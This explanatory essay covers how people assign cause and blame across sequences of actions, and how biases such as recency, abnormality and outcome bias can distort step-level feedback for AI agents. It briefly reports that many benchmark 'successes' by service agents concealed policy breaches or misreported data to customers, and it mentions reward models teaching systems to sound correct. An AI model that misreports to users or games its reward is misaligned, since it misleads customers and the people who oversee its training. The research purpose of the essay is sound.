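# How people assign blame across a sequence of actions, and what this does to step-by-step feedback for AI agents

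## What step-by-step feedback asks of a human judge

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final result. People face an everyday version of it when they ask what was to blame for something going wrong. They tend to blame later actions and unusual actions more than the effects of those actions warrant, and they judge the same action more harshly once they know it ended badly. Some of this is error, but some may be reasonable inference from incomplete information.

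These tendencies matter for AI because developers increasingly train AI agents on judgments about single actions. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by searching, querying databases, running commands and sending messages, and reading the results. If a judge blames the wrong action, that error can become part of the agent's training signal.

### Judging results and judging steps

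A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw and did in one attempt at a task. A step is one action in a trajectory, together with its reasoning or tool call (a request to an outside program, such as a database). A segment is a run of consecutive steps judged as a unit. Trajectories vary a good deal in length. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. Failed attempts to answer questions from Wikipedia averaged about five steps, and failed customer-service conversations averaged about sixteen. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe trajectories that may run to hundreds of actions.

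Outcome feedback is a judgment on the final result alone, while process feedback consists of judgments on steps or segments. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task, grade-school math. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. People cannot judge every step a model will take, so developers use the labels to train a process reward model, which scores new steps automatically. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such models as central to fine-grained credit assignment and to methods that use extra computation when answering.

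Developers want process feedback partly because a step label shows where an error is, while a final result carries very little information. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome feedback as showing the learner what happened at each step and how the attempt ended, but never whether a given step was correct. Lightman and colleagues point out that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more verdict of "wrong" adds little.

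Bad steps can also lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of feedback produced similar rates of wrong final answers but differed in how often faulty reasoning lay behind the right ones. Among solutions with a correct answer, 14.0% contained a reasoning error in the best earlier system, compared with 3.4% in their own best system. They concluded that low rates need either process feedback or a reward model that emulates it. For agents the problem looks larger. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined airline and retail service tasks that a benchmark had scored as successes. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27–78% of these successes concealed a violation, such as breaking a policy or misreporting data to the customer. A language model did most of the judging, so the figures depend on its reliability.

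Step labels are expensive, and they can make a system worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a reward model that favors plausible-looking steps may teach a system to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Much therefore depends on what labelers think a label means.

### Four questions behind one label

A judge who marks a step as bad may be answering any of these questions, often without noticing which:

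- Wrongness: was this step wrong by the standard of the task?
- Causation: did it cause the failure?
- Lost chance: how far did it lower the chance of success?
- Blame: how blameworthy was it?

The answers often agree, which makes the questions easy to confuse, but they differ in some ordinary cases. An agent that skips a required identity check for a customer who turns out to be genuine has done something wrong but caused no failure. An agent that picks the slower of two permitted routes, and so runs out of time more often, lowers its chance of success without breaking any rule. An agent that deletes notes it would have needed later also lowers its chance of success, but if the server crashes before it needs them, the deletion has no part in the failure.

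Causation concerns what happened in one particular attempt. To judge it, people commonly imagine a counterfactual, a version of events in which something happened differently, and ask whether the result would have changed. Usually, any of several changes would have altered the result. People then often pick out one of the event's many causes as "the" cause, which is called causal selection. Lost chance instead concerns how often, on average, the agent would succeed if it continued from this point many times.

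Published labeling schemes mix these questions. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, defined as a step that contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. This definition combines error with lost chance of success. Lightman and colleagues told labelers to rate a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, and neutral if it was correct but contained only easily checked computations and made no progress. They also gave labelers the correct final answer to help them clear up their own misunderstandings, so labelers could see that a solution had failed while judging its steps.

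Fan and colleagues label each step of a tool-using agent +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. Under their error-propagation rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. A correct calculation on bad data therefore gets −1 because of an earlier step. Other schemes mark only the first error. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.1% of the step labels, which is good evidence that people can apply the rule consistently, but people can agree on a label even when it combines the answers to several questions. The language models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later in the trajectory. The prompt for these models included an instruction to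 avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it.

The ambiguity carries over into the models that developers train on such labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that "process reward model" sometimes means a model of whether steps are correct and sometimes a model of whether the attempt will eventually succeed. They use the first meaning. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the second, and defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given everything up to and including that step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue against scoring steps for correctness itself, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer.

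### What blame adds to causation

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes blame from two similar judgments. People can evaluate an event (it is bad that a window broke), and they can call an action wrong (one should not throw stones at windows). Blame is directed at a person, and it requires warrant. Someone may get away with saying that an act is just wrong without being able to explain why, but it is socially unacceptable to say that a person deserves blame without giving grounds.

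Their path model of blame describes those grounds. The observer notices that an event violated a norm and determines that an agent caused it. If no agent caused it, the observer may feel angry or sad but doesn't blame anyone. The observer then judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons and assigns less blame if they justify the act, and more if they don't. If not, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity). Capacity includes both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it.

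Suppose a bookkeeper sends out last year's figures as this year's. If she did it to hide a loss, her reason adds to the blame. If it was an accident, blame depends largely on whether checking the year was her job and whether her screen showed the year. If the screen didn't show it, most people would blame her less, even though she still caused the error and the harm is the same. Many experiments support the roles of intention and capacity in this model, but Malle and colleagues call the direct evidence on obligation sparse, since most studies hold it constant.

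Several parts of the model apply fairly easily to a software agent. The agent's error need not be a moral offense, since most breaches of nonmoral norms, such as dressing wrongly for the opera, should set off the same process, with less need to justify the blame. Causality applies directly. Obligation corresponds to the agent's instructions and the ordinary standards of the task. Capacity corresponds to the information the agent had at that step and the tools it could call, both of which a judge can look up in the trajectory. Judges can also be asked about such factors one at a time. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), for example, turned the model into yes-or-no questions about the fault of the legal persons involved in harms from AI.

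Intention and reasons are harder to judge. Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and this may not be what produced the action, though a judge will naturally read it as the agent's reasons. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, cutting the written reasoning short left the model's answers essentially unchanged. It is also unclear whether an AI agent can be blamed at all. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) quotes Goetze's view that "blame without a responsible subject is merely shouting into the void". Malle and colleagues require an agent that can understand and remember norms and adjust its behavior through intentional control, and whether a language model does this is disputed.

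People still blame AI systems. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the system an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. So one cannot assume that annotators set blame aside because they are judging software. They may also assign blame without much care. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, people apply lower standards of evidence for blame when they are anonymous or interacting online. The article concerns people who blame other people, but an annotator reviewing an agent's log is usually both anonymous and online.

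### Value and advantage

Lost chance has an exact form in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Count success as 1 and failure as 0. Let s stand for the situation at some point in a trajectory, meaning the task and everything on record so far, and let a stand for a possible next action. The value V(s) is the chance that the task succeeds if the same agent carries on from s. Write Q(s, a) for the chance of success if the agent takes action a in s and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference:

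A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's average action at that point. Since V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it takes each one, the advantages at any point average to zero with the same weights.

Advantage separates the quality of an action from the quality of the position in which the agent took it. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and another that raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking the steps by the chance of success after each one favors the harmful step. They also show that a step's measured advantage depends on who finishes the task after the step. A very capable model can succeed as easily after a useless step as before it, so measuring by that model's chances would show no loss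 from the step. Similarly, a human judge who imagines finishing the task herself may underestimate the harm of a mistake if the agent is less likely than she is to recover from it.

Actions do not settle everything. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that the result of a trajectory splits exactly into the agent's starting value, the effects of its actions and the effects of chance. For a task that simply succeeds or fails, this gives:

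result = V(start) + sum of the advantages + luck

Luck here is the difference between how things turned out and what one should have expected after each action.

### The refund report

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent must send a report of this year's total refunds. The value at the start is 0.80.

| Step | What the agent does | Value afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the ticket | 0.80 | 0 |
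| 2 | Queries last year's table by mistake | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 3 | Runs an unusual but harmless command | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | Computes the total without checking the date | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 5 | Sends the report | 0.10 | 0 |

The agent's report is wrong. This example assumes that the tools always return the same replies to the same requests, so the change in value at each step is that step's advantage. After step 2 the agent still has a 0.30 chance of success, mainly because it sometimes notices the wrong year. We assume it checks the date one time in four before computing the total, and then succeeds with probability 0.90. If it does not check, it succeeds only if the two years' figures coincide, which has probability 0.10. Its overall chance is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30, as in the table. Checking would have had an advantage of +0.60, and not checking has an advantage of −0.20. This agent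 never checks the date after computing the total, so sending the report does not change its chance of success.

The five advantages sum to −0.70, which lowers the starting value of 0.80 to 0.10. The result was 0, and the remaining −0.10 is luck, because the figures could have coincided but did not.

In a second case, the agent takes the same five steps, with the same wrong table and missing check, but the two years' figures happen to match, so the report is right. The changes in value are still 0, −0.50, 0, −0.20 and 0, and only the luck differs, at +0.90. The agent would lose 0.10 by chance nine times in ten and gain 0.90 one time in ten, so the effect of luck averages to zero.

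Outcome feedback marks one twin as a success and the other as a failure. A judge asked which steps were wrong should treat the twins alike and mark steps 2 and 4 in both, provided that the task called for a date check. A judge asked about causation should treat them differently, since only one contains a failure. Both mistakes count as causes of that failure, because the right table or a date check would very probably have prevented the wrong report. Step 5 delivered the report, but the agent would also have failed the task by withholding it. If the table had a misleading name, a judge might blame the agent more for step 4 than for step 2, because it could hardly have known better at step 2, even though step 4 lowered the chance of success by less than half as much. Under the error-propagation rule of Fan and colleagues, step 5 also gets −1 because it depends on the wrong total, although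 its advantage is 0.

The recency effect, the tendency to assign more causation or blame to later events, would put too much blame on step 5, the last thing the agent did before the wrong report arrived. Step 5 would deserve more blame if the instructions had called for a final review before sending, because skipping the review would then be a mistake in its own right. The abnormality effect, the same tendency for rare or norm-breaking actions, would draw blame to step 3. A judge has some reason to be suspicious of the odd command unless they know it was harmless. Outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse because it happened to end badly, would lead a judge to mark steps 2 and 4 more harshly in the twin with the wrong report than in the twin with the right one. A wrong report is a fair hint that something went wrong earlier if the judge has overlooked the wrong table,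 but a judge who has already seen both mistakes learns nothing more about them from whether the figures coincided.

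## Why later actions draw more blame, and when earlier ones do

People single out the last event in a sequence even when nobody has done anything wrong. In 1990 the psychologists Miller and Gunasegaram asked participants to imagine Jones and Cooper, who each toss a coin and win a cash prize if the coins match. Jones goes first and tosses a head. Cooper then tosses a tail, so neither wins. *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been* (Byrne, Culhane and Tasso, 1995) reports that more than 80% of participants found it easier to imagine Cooper tossing a head than Jones tossing a tail. *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues) reports that 92% thought Jones was more likely to blame Cooper than Cooper was to blame Jones. Participants were predicting how the players would react, and some may have expected Jones to be unfair.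 As Byrne, Culhane and Tasso point out, neither player logically deserves more blame, because the result was a matter of chance.

Miller and Gunasegaram found the same tendency when people made choices. Some participants played students who read an article and guessed which questions a teacher would ask about it. When the teacher's questions did not match their guesses, they were more critical of the teacher if the questions had been written after they guessed than before. Other participants played the teacher and picked easier questions when the student had already finished studying, presumably because they expected more of the blame if they acted last.

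### How reliable the effect is

Three bachelor's theses from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology repeated this work. Killingberg (2023) preregistered two replications, which means fixing the predictions before collecting data. One repeated the coin toss with 211 participants, and the other repeated a later study of the same effect with 664. In both, people tended to undo the most recent event, meaning they imagined it happening differently. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, replicated the coin-toss results for undoing, guilt and blame, and Eriksen found the same three results in replications of two earlier studies. The students shared a supervisor, so their results are not fully independent, but the basic effect looks reliable.

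The tendency to undo the last action is weaker in stories from ordinary life. Segura and McCloy (2003), in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, told 132 students about Maria, who does some household tasks, leaves the house and has a car accident. The students completed a sentence about how she could have avoided the accident by leaving out one of the tasks. When the story listed nine tasks, 26% chose the last one, and no more than 10% chose any other. With six tasks, 18% chose the last one, but this was clearly higher than the share for only two of the others. With three tasks, 29% chose the last one, which was not reliably more than the 17% and 19% who chose the other two.

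Even in the longest story, about three-quarters of the students gave some other answer. Segura and McCloy suggest that people see unrelated chores as a sequence only when there are enough of them. If length matters in the same way for agents, the effect should be easier to find in a sixteen-step customer-service conversation than in a five-step search.

### When the first event gets the blame

The reverse tendency, to assign more causation or blame to earlier events, is called a primacy effect. Wells, Taylor and Turtle (1987) described someone who arrives late after a series of events, each leading to the next. According to Gerstenberg and colleagues, participants rated the earliest event as a greater cause of the lateness than any later one. *Relative importance of prior and immediate events* reports a similar result from two experiments. In the first, 170 undergraduates judged team members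 who had started or finished solving a problem. In the second, 206 undergraduates rated earlier and more immediate causes of four life events. Participants gave more weight to the earlier causes, and the second experiment traced this to the causal order of the events rather than their order in time.

The usual explanation distinguishes causal chains from temporal sequences. In a causal chain, later events depend on earlier ones. For example, a power cut stops an alarm clock, so its owner oversleeps and misses a train. In a temporal sequence, such as the two coin tosses, one event follows another without depending on it. People tend to give more weight to earlier events in causal chains (primacy) and to later events in temporal sequences (recency). There are exceptions. Gerstenberg and colleagues cite work by N'Gbala and Branscombe (1995) in which people saw later events in a causal chain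 as more important.

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, also found higher ratings for later events in causal chains that ended badly. Participants rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. In a second experiment, participants gave higher ratings on both scales when the harm was easier to foresee. Foreseeability may explain some recency effects outside the laboratory, because a person who acts shortly before an accident can often foresee more than someone who acted hours earlier. That is a good reason to blame the later person more, but not a reason to think the later action did more to cause the accident.

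An agent's trajectory has features of both kinds of sequence. Later steps depend on earlier ones for their information. In the refund report, the total in step 4 came from the table the agent queried in step 2. But the agent made a new choice when it skipped the date check in step 4. The wrong table did not force that choice in the way that a power cut forces a clock to stop. Other tasks are closer to the coin toss. An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car can make an unrelated mistake in each booking.

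These experiments therefore don't show whether judges will generally blame an agent's earlier or later actions more. Judges may trace the blame back to the source if they see one error running through the whole trajectory, but may blame the last failed step if they see a list of separate chores.

### Crediting events by how much they change the odds

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that a single rule produces both primacy and recency. People take the events in order and ask how far each one changed the probability of the result, given what had already happened. They then assign causation according to the size of the change:

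credit for event t = size of [P(result after event t) − P(result before event t)]

In the coin toss, the chance of winning is 0.5 at the start and still 0.5 after Jones tosses a head, because Cooper's coin is equally likely to match it or not. Cooper's toss then changes the chance to 1 if the coins match or 0 if they differ. Jones therefore gets a credit of 0 and Cooper a credit of 0.5.

The same rule gives a primacy effect when the first event changes the chance of the outcome most. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe a game show from one of Spellman's experiments, in which Allen's performance decides whether his teammate Barry gets an easy or a hard task, and the team wins if Barry succeeds. In one version, Barry has a 90% chance of succeeding at the easy task and a 10% chance at the hard one. Suppose Allen does well half the time, so the team starts with a 50% chance of winning. If he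 does badly, that chance falls by 40 percentage points to 10%, and Barry's failure then lowers it by only 10 points, to zero.

| What happens | Chance at start | After first event | After second event | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones tosses a head, Cooper a tail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Second |
| Allen does badly, Barry fails | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | First |
| Allen does well, Barry fails | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | Second |
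| First player draws blue, second red | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0 | Second |
| First player draws red, second blue | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 | Second, barely |

The last two rows apply the rule to a game that Killingberg gave to 327 further participants. Players drew marbles from a sack of 30 red and 70 blue ones and had to draw the same color. If each player draws from the full sack, they match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. By Spellman's rule, the recency effect should be strong when the first player draws the common color and almost vanish when the first player draws the rare one. Killingberg found that the odds affected the tendency to undo the later event, which an explanation based on order alone would not predict. But a red marble is also the more unusual draw, so abnormality could have contributed.

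Spellman found support for the rule in four experiments with college students, covering both causal and noncausal sequences. The rule is also close to the accounting in the refund report, because if the result is success, the change in its probability at each event is the change in value at that step. Under this account, a recency effect can be quite reasonable, since late events often determine a result that was still uncertain after the earlier ones.

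### Where the account fails

In one scenario, an assassin poisons a criminal's drink. Before the poison can work, another assassin runs the criminal's car off the road, and the criminal dies when it explodes. *Causal Selection and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Jiménez-Leal, 2013) uses this scenario to examine Mandel's (2003) finding that people pick the crash as the cause of death. By Spellman's rule, nearly all the credit should go to the poison, because it had already made death almost certain.

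Mandel argues that people answer questions about causes and questions about prevention differently. When asked for the cause, they look for an event that was enough to bring about what happened, but when asked how the result could have been avoided, they look for something that would have prevented it. Jiménez-Leal objects that the two questions often describe the result differently, since one is about a particular event and the other is about how the whole situation turned out. In three experiments, he varied such wording and the format of the answers, and he reports cases in which judgments about causes and about alternatives no longer differed.

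This dispute also affects Spellman's rule, because a change in probability depends on which result is meant. The poison makes "the criminal dies" almost certain, but the crash accounts for nearly all of the increase in the probability of "the criminal dies in an exploding car". In the refund report, sending the report (step 5) did not change the task's chance of success, which is all that value measures, but it greatly raised the chance that someone would receive a wrong report. A judge who has that second result in mind has a reason to pick step 5 as the cause.

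*The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been* (Byrne, Segura and colleagues, 2000) describes a different problem for Spellman's rule. In the study's game, two players win if they pick cards of the same color. The first player picks a card, a technical fault stops the game, and after the restart the same player picks again. Participants still tended to imagine changing the other player's later pick if the new card had the same color as the old one, but not if the color had changed. The chance of a match after the restart is 0.5 in both versions, so Spellman's rule predicts the same judgment for both.

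Byrne and colleagues argue that people normally treat the first event as given and look for a way the later one could have fitted it. The interrupted game gives them a ready alternative to the first event, so they more often imagine the first event going differently. Byrne, Culhane and Tasso had already used the interrupted game, with 75 students in one experiment, to argue against the simpler idea that the latest event is fresher in memory. The second event is the latest in both versions, so if memory explained the effect, the interruption should not have removed it. Nordbø also removed and even reversed the effect in an extension of the coin-toss study, and concluded that the results favor the counterfactual explanation over Spellman's.

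These experiments mostly concern which event people undo, whereas Spellman asked about causation and reported ruling out ease of undoing as the explanation. Each account may be right about its own question. Spellman also found that the order in which people learn about events matters, along with the order in which the events occur. But Byrne and colleagues found the usual preference for the later pick whether the story mentioned it first or second. So it is unclear whether showing a judge the steps of a trajectory in a different order would remove the effect.

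### Three athletes and a 15-point threshold

Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed another problem in Spellman's data. In some versions of the game show, Barry was equally good at both tasks, so Allen's performance made no difference to the team's chances. Participants still gave Allen more credit for a win, and less responsibility for a loss, when he had done well. *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) describes a study designed to separate how well someone performs from how much the performance matters.

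Forty-one observers judged 32 teams in an invented Olympic sport. Each team had three athletes, who performed one after another and scored from 0 to 10. The team qualified if its total reached 15, and each athlete knew the earlier scores. The observers rated the team's chance of qualifying after each score. Then they saw all three scores together and rated each athlete's blame for a loss or credit for a win on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

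If the first two athletes scored 4 or less between them, the team could not qualify even if the last athlete scored a perfect 10. If they scored 15 or more, the team had already qualified. Observers blamed the last athlete less when the loss was already certain, as Spellman's rule predicts. But they still blamed her less for a high score than for a low one, even though her score could no longer change the result. Her score had a much larger effect on blame (partial eta squared of 0.76) than whether the result was already certain (0.15).

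In eight of the teams, all three athletes had the same score, so only their order could explain a difference in ratings. The last athlete got 1.97 points less blame than the average of her teammates when the loss was already certain, but almost the same amount as they did (a difference of 0.11) when the result was still open.

Even the result for open losses fits Spellman's account poorly. Across all the losses that were still open after two athletes, observers in the two experiments put the team's chance of qualifying at about 26 out of 100 on average, and the last score reduced it to zero. If the team began with a roughly even chance, the first two athletes together lowered it about as much as the last one did alone, so by Spellman's rule the last athlete should have got about twice as much blame as either teammate. This rough calculation suggests that equal performance can outweigh an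 unequal effect on the odds when a judge sees all the scores side by side.

In a second experiment, another 78 participants judged the same scores but were told that the athletes did not know how their teammates had done. In teams with identical scores, participants no longer reduced the last athlete's blame, whether the athletes had performed at the same time or one after another. Observers therefore seem to have excused a poor score only when the athlete could have known that effort was pointless.

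Gerstenberg and Lagnado argue that these judgments are reasonable. A good score in a lost competition shows that the athlete could have helped in a closer one, while a poor score leaves it unclear whether she couldn't do better or didn't try. Blame and credit may also encourage better performance next time. They propose extending Spellman's rule so that an action counts for more if it would have made a difference in similar situations. They admit that their data don't rule out the possibility that observers started from each athlete's score and then adjusted their ratings.

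Their proposal draws on a formal definition by Chockler and Halpern (2004), which gives a cause a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that cause. If an agent breaks two rules and either breach is enough to fail the task, each breach gets 1/2, because the failure depends on it only after one change, removing the other breach. Spellman's rule instead gives all the credit to the earlier breach.

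### When either event would have been enough

An outcome is overdetermined when each of several events would have been enough to produce it, as when either of two breaches would fail the task. Henne and colleagues (2021) compared such cases with ordinary ones in five experiments with 5,507 participants. In ordinary cases, people judged the later event to be more of a cause, as when they say that the last basket, rather than the first, won a game. In overdetermined cases, they judged the earlier event to be more of a cause.

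Spellman's rule can explain this reversal, since the first sufficient event settles the result and the second changes nothing. Henne and colleagues explain it by extending a counterfactual model, which is based on the alternatives that come to mind. They found that people tend to imagine changing the later event in both ordinary and overdetermined cases. In an ordinary case, that change would have altered the result, so the later event seems like the cause. In an overdetermined case, the result would have been the same, so the later event seems to make no difference and people treat the earlier one as the cause.

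They also tested this explanation by telling participants which event to imagine differently. Imagining a change to the earlier event weakened the contrast between the two kinds of case, and imagining a change to the later event strengthened it. So at least part of the order effect depends on what the person assigning blame imagines, even when the facts stay the same.

The primacy effect could lead a judge to miss an agent's second serious mistake. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger and later deletes the customer's account, and either act alone fails the task. The email has already reduced the chance of success to zero, so the deletion can't lower it further. A judge who marks only the email gives a fair answer about which step lowered the chance of success, but misses that the deletion was also plainly wrong.

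### Separating changes in probability from position

Even a real change in probability does not always justify blame, because some or all of it may be luck. In the coin toss, the whole change of −0.5 at Cooper's turn is luck, since he could not choose how his coin would land. His toss settled the game, but he did not play worse than Jones. The teacher who wrote questions after the students had guessed may have settled whether the two lists matched, but without seeing the guesses, that teacher was no better able to match them than one who wrote first.

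An agent is often in a better position than Cooper because it can read the results of its earlier steps before it acts, so a late step may really be a missed chance to catch a mistake. In the refund report, the agent missed such a chance when it skipped the date check at step 4, but not when it sent the report at step 5.

Marking late steps more harshly is therefore not enough to show bias, since the largest drops in value may really come late. Testing for bias requires comparing steps whose effects on the chance of success are known. If a judge wrongly says that step 5 lowered that chance more than step 4 did, position has distorted the answer. But if the judge was asked what caused a wrong report to reach someone, choosing step 5 may be sensible.

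No current model predicts the distortion well enough for us to subtract it from people's labels. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) asked people what would have happened under different conditions and which cause was responsible, in a realistic situation where both near and distant causes only sometimes had their effects. A new model did as well as the leading ones, but none of them predicted the full range of people's judgments.

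## Why unusual actions draw more blame, and a model of both effects

An action's position in the sequence cannot explain every difference in blame, because people also assign unequal blame for simultaneous actions. In a story by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk for the administrative assistants. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take her pens as often as the assistants do. One day, an assistant and a professor each take a pen at the same time. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused this problem than that the assistant had.

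*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a follow-up by other researchers in which professors were allowed to take pens too. Participants were then significantly less inclined to call the professor the cause. The professor did the same thing in both versions, so the change in the rule explains the different judgments.

### Rare actions and forbidden actions

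Something can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. A sunny winter in Oregon is rare but breaks no rule. The professors' action was common among professors, but it was against the rules. Rarity also seems to affect which cause people name. When a dropped match starts a forest fire, people name the match as the cause and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. If oxygen were rare and people struck matches all day, they would probably name the oxygen.

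Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the pen story so that the action that broke the rule was no longer the rare one. The assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, and the professors were forbidden to but always did. Participants still tended to pick the professor as the cause, even though the assistant's action was rarer. People's own moral views have a similar influence. In a study of abortion and euthanasia by Cushman and colleagues (2008), participants who disagreed about whether an action was wrong also disagreed about what it had caused.

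A shortcut that an agent's instructions forbid is wrong by the standard of the task, however often the agent takes it. A permitted command that few people have seen is not wrong by that standard, so a judge who marks it down needs some other reason.

### When both events were needed, and when either was enough

Icard and colleagues tested whether the abnormality effect depends on how the causes combine. In one story, Billy and Suzy are in a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector goes off only if two people are present, and in others one person is enough. Billy is either supposed to be there or has been told to stay away. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The first experiment used four such stories about broken rules and analyzed answers from 426 people. The second used four stories about rare and common events,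 with 370 people.

| Event being judged | Both events needed | Either event enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Rare | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Common | 4.58 | 4.67 |

People gave higher ratings to an event that was rare or broke a rule when both events were necessary for the result, and lower ratings when either event alone would have been enough. The reversal was smaller than the original effect for broken rules, but it appeared in both experiments.

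The abnormality of one event can also change how people rate another. In a scenario from Kominsky and colleagues (2015), Alex wins a game if his coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a certain number. The coin lands heads and he rolls a 12. People gave the coin less credit for the win when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The difference disappeared if either the coin or the dice could win the game alone. An agent's ordinary mistake may therefore receive less blame when the failure also depended on a bizarre one.

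### A broken rule against a later action

Another experiment varied both rule-breaking and the order of actions. Alice and Zoe work for a company whose central computer has a fault that nobody knows about. Whenever two people are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. Each participant read one of 18 versions of the story. When asked who had caused the result, 1,283 participants chose Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

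When the two women logged in at the same moment and neither broke a rule, 81.5% of participants chose both. Participants showed a recency effect when one woman logged in half an hour after the other, even though both did the same thing. Only 39.5% then chose both, and 43.9% chose the later one alone.

In other versions, the company allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone was always free to answer the phone. Zoe logged in anyway. When both logged in at the same moment, 80.4% of participants named Zoe alone. When Zoe logged in first and Alice followed, recency should have led participants to name Alice, but 62.7% still named Zoe alone and only 14.7% named Alice. The broken rule outweighed the order of the actions even though the rule had nothing to do with the email.

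Similarly, if two steps in an agent's trajectory both contributed to a failure and one also broke an unrelated formatting rule, a judge is likely to give that step most of the blame. But Zoe's login helped trigger the email, so the experiment doesn't show that people blame rule-breaking that has no effect.

### Why abnormality changes the judgment

One explanation is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and they more readily imagine normal events than abnormal ones. It is easy to imagine the professor following the rule and leaving the pen, in which case the receptionist has something to write with. Icard and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Sometimes people imagine the event missing and check whether the result would have gone away (necessity). At other times they imagine it present and check whether it would have produced the result even if other things had been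 different (sufficiency). The more normal the event, the more often they imagine it present. If c is the normality of the event and d is the normality of the other event, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

strength when both are needed = (1 − c) × 1 + c × d

strength when either is enough = (1 − c) × 0 + c × 1 = c

An abnormal event has a low c, so people mostly imagine it missing. If the result needed both events, removing the abnormal one always prevents it, and that event gets a high strength. If either event was enough, removing the abnormal one changes nothing, and its strength is low. Icard and colleagues derived the reversal from this formula before they tested it. Knobe and Icard later reported that data from 1,008 participants supported two further predictions. One is that breaking a norm raises an agent's causal rating more when the other agent breaks one too. The formula predicts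 this because lowering c raises the strength by more when d is small.

In Alicke's culpable control model, people react badly to a person or an action and then exaggerate its causal role to justify the blame they already want to assign. *The Psychologist* describes Alicke's 1992 study of a speeding driver who has an accident on his way home. People saw the driver as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present, even though his motive made no difference to how the cars collided.

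Icard and colleagues point out that a wish to blame cannot easily explain why people rate a rule-breaker as less of a cause when either event alone was enough to cause the outcome. That wish may still play some part, because in their experiment rule-breaking raised the ratings least in the one story with a good ending. They suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a good result to someone who behaved badly.

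A third possibility is that participants who are asked whether a person caused something answer whether that person is accountable for it. Samland and Waldmann (2016) argue for this explanation and report five experiments that favor it. In their account, norms affect causal judgments by affecting judgments of accountability, which also depend on mitigating factors such as whether the person acted intentionally and knew the norm. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* supports the same idea. In its first experiment, participants learned the causal relations trial by trial, and norms then no longer influenced their causal judgments.

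In *Two Types of Typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) also connect causal judgments about people with responsibility, but they question the common view that rare actions seem more causal. They separate what is typical for a particular person from what is typical for people in general. Their account makes a different prediction for each, both contrary to the common view, and they report experimental results that match these predictions. So the effect of rarity is better established for dice and marbles than for people's choices, which are closer to what an agent does.

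In one version of the story of Alice and Zoe, the double login deleted important customer emails, and nobody had broken a rule. The share of participants who chose both women fell from 81.5% to 48.6%, and the share who chose neither rose from 11.1% to 43.2%. This pattern makes sense if participants heard "who caused it?" as "who is responsible for it?" and thought that nobody could be responsible for a harm that nobody could foresee. They should have named a culprit more often if they wanted someone to blame, and their answers should not have changed if only norms mattered.

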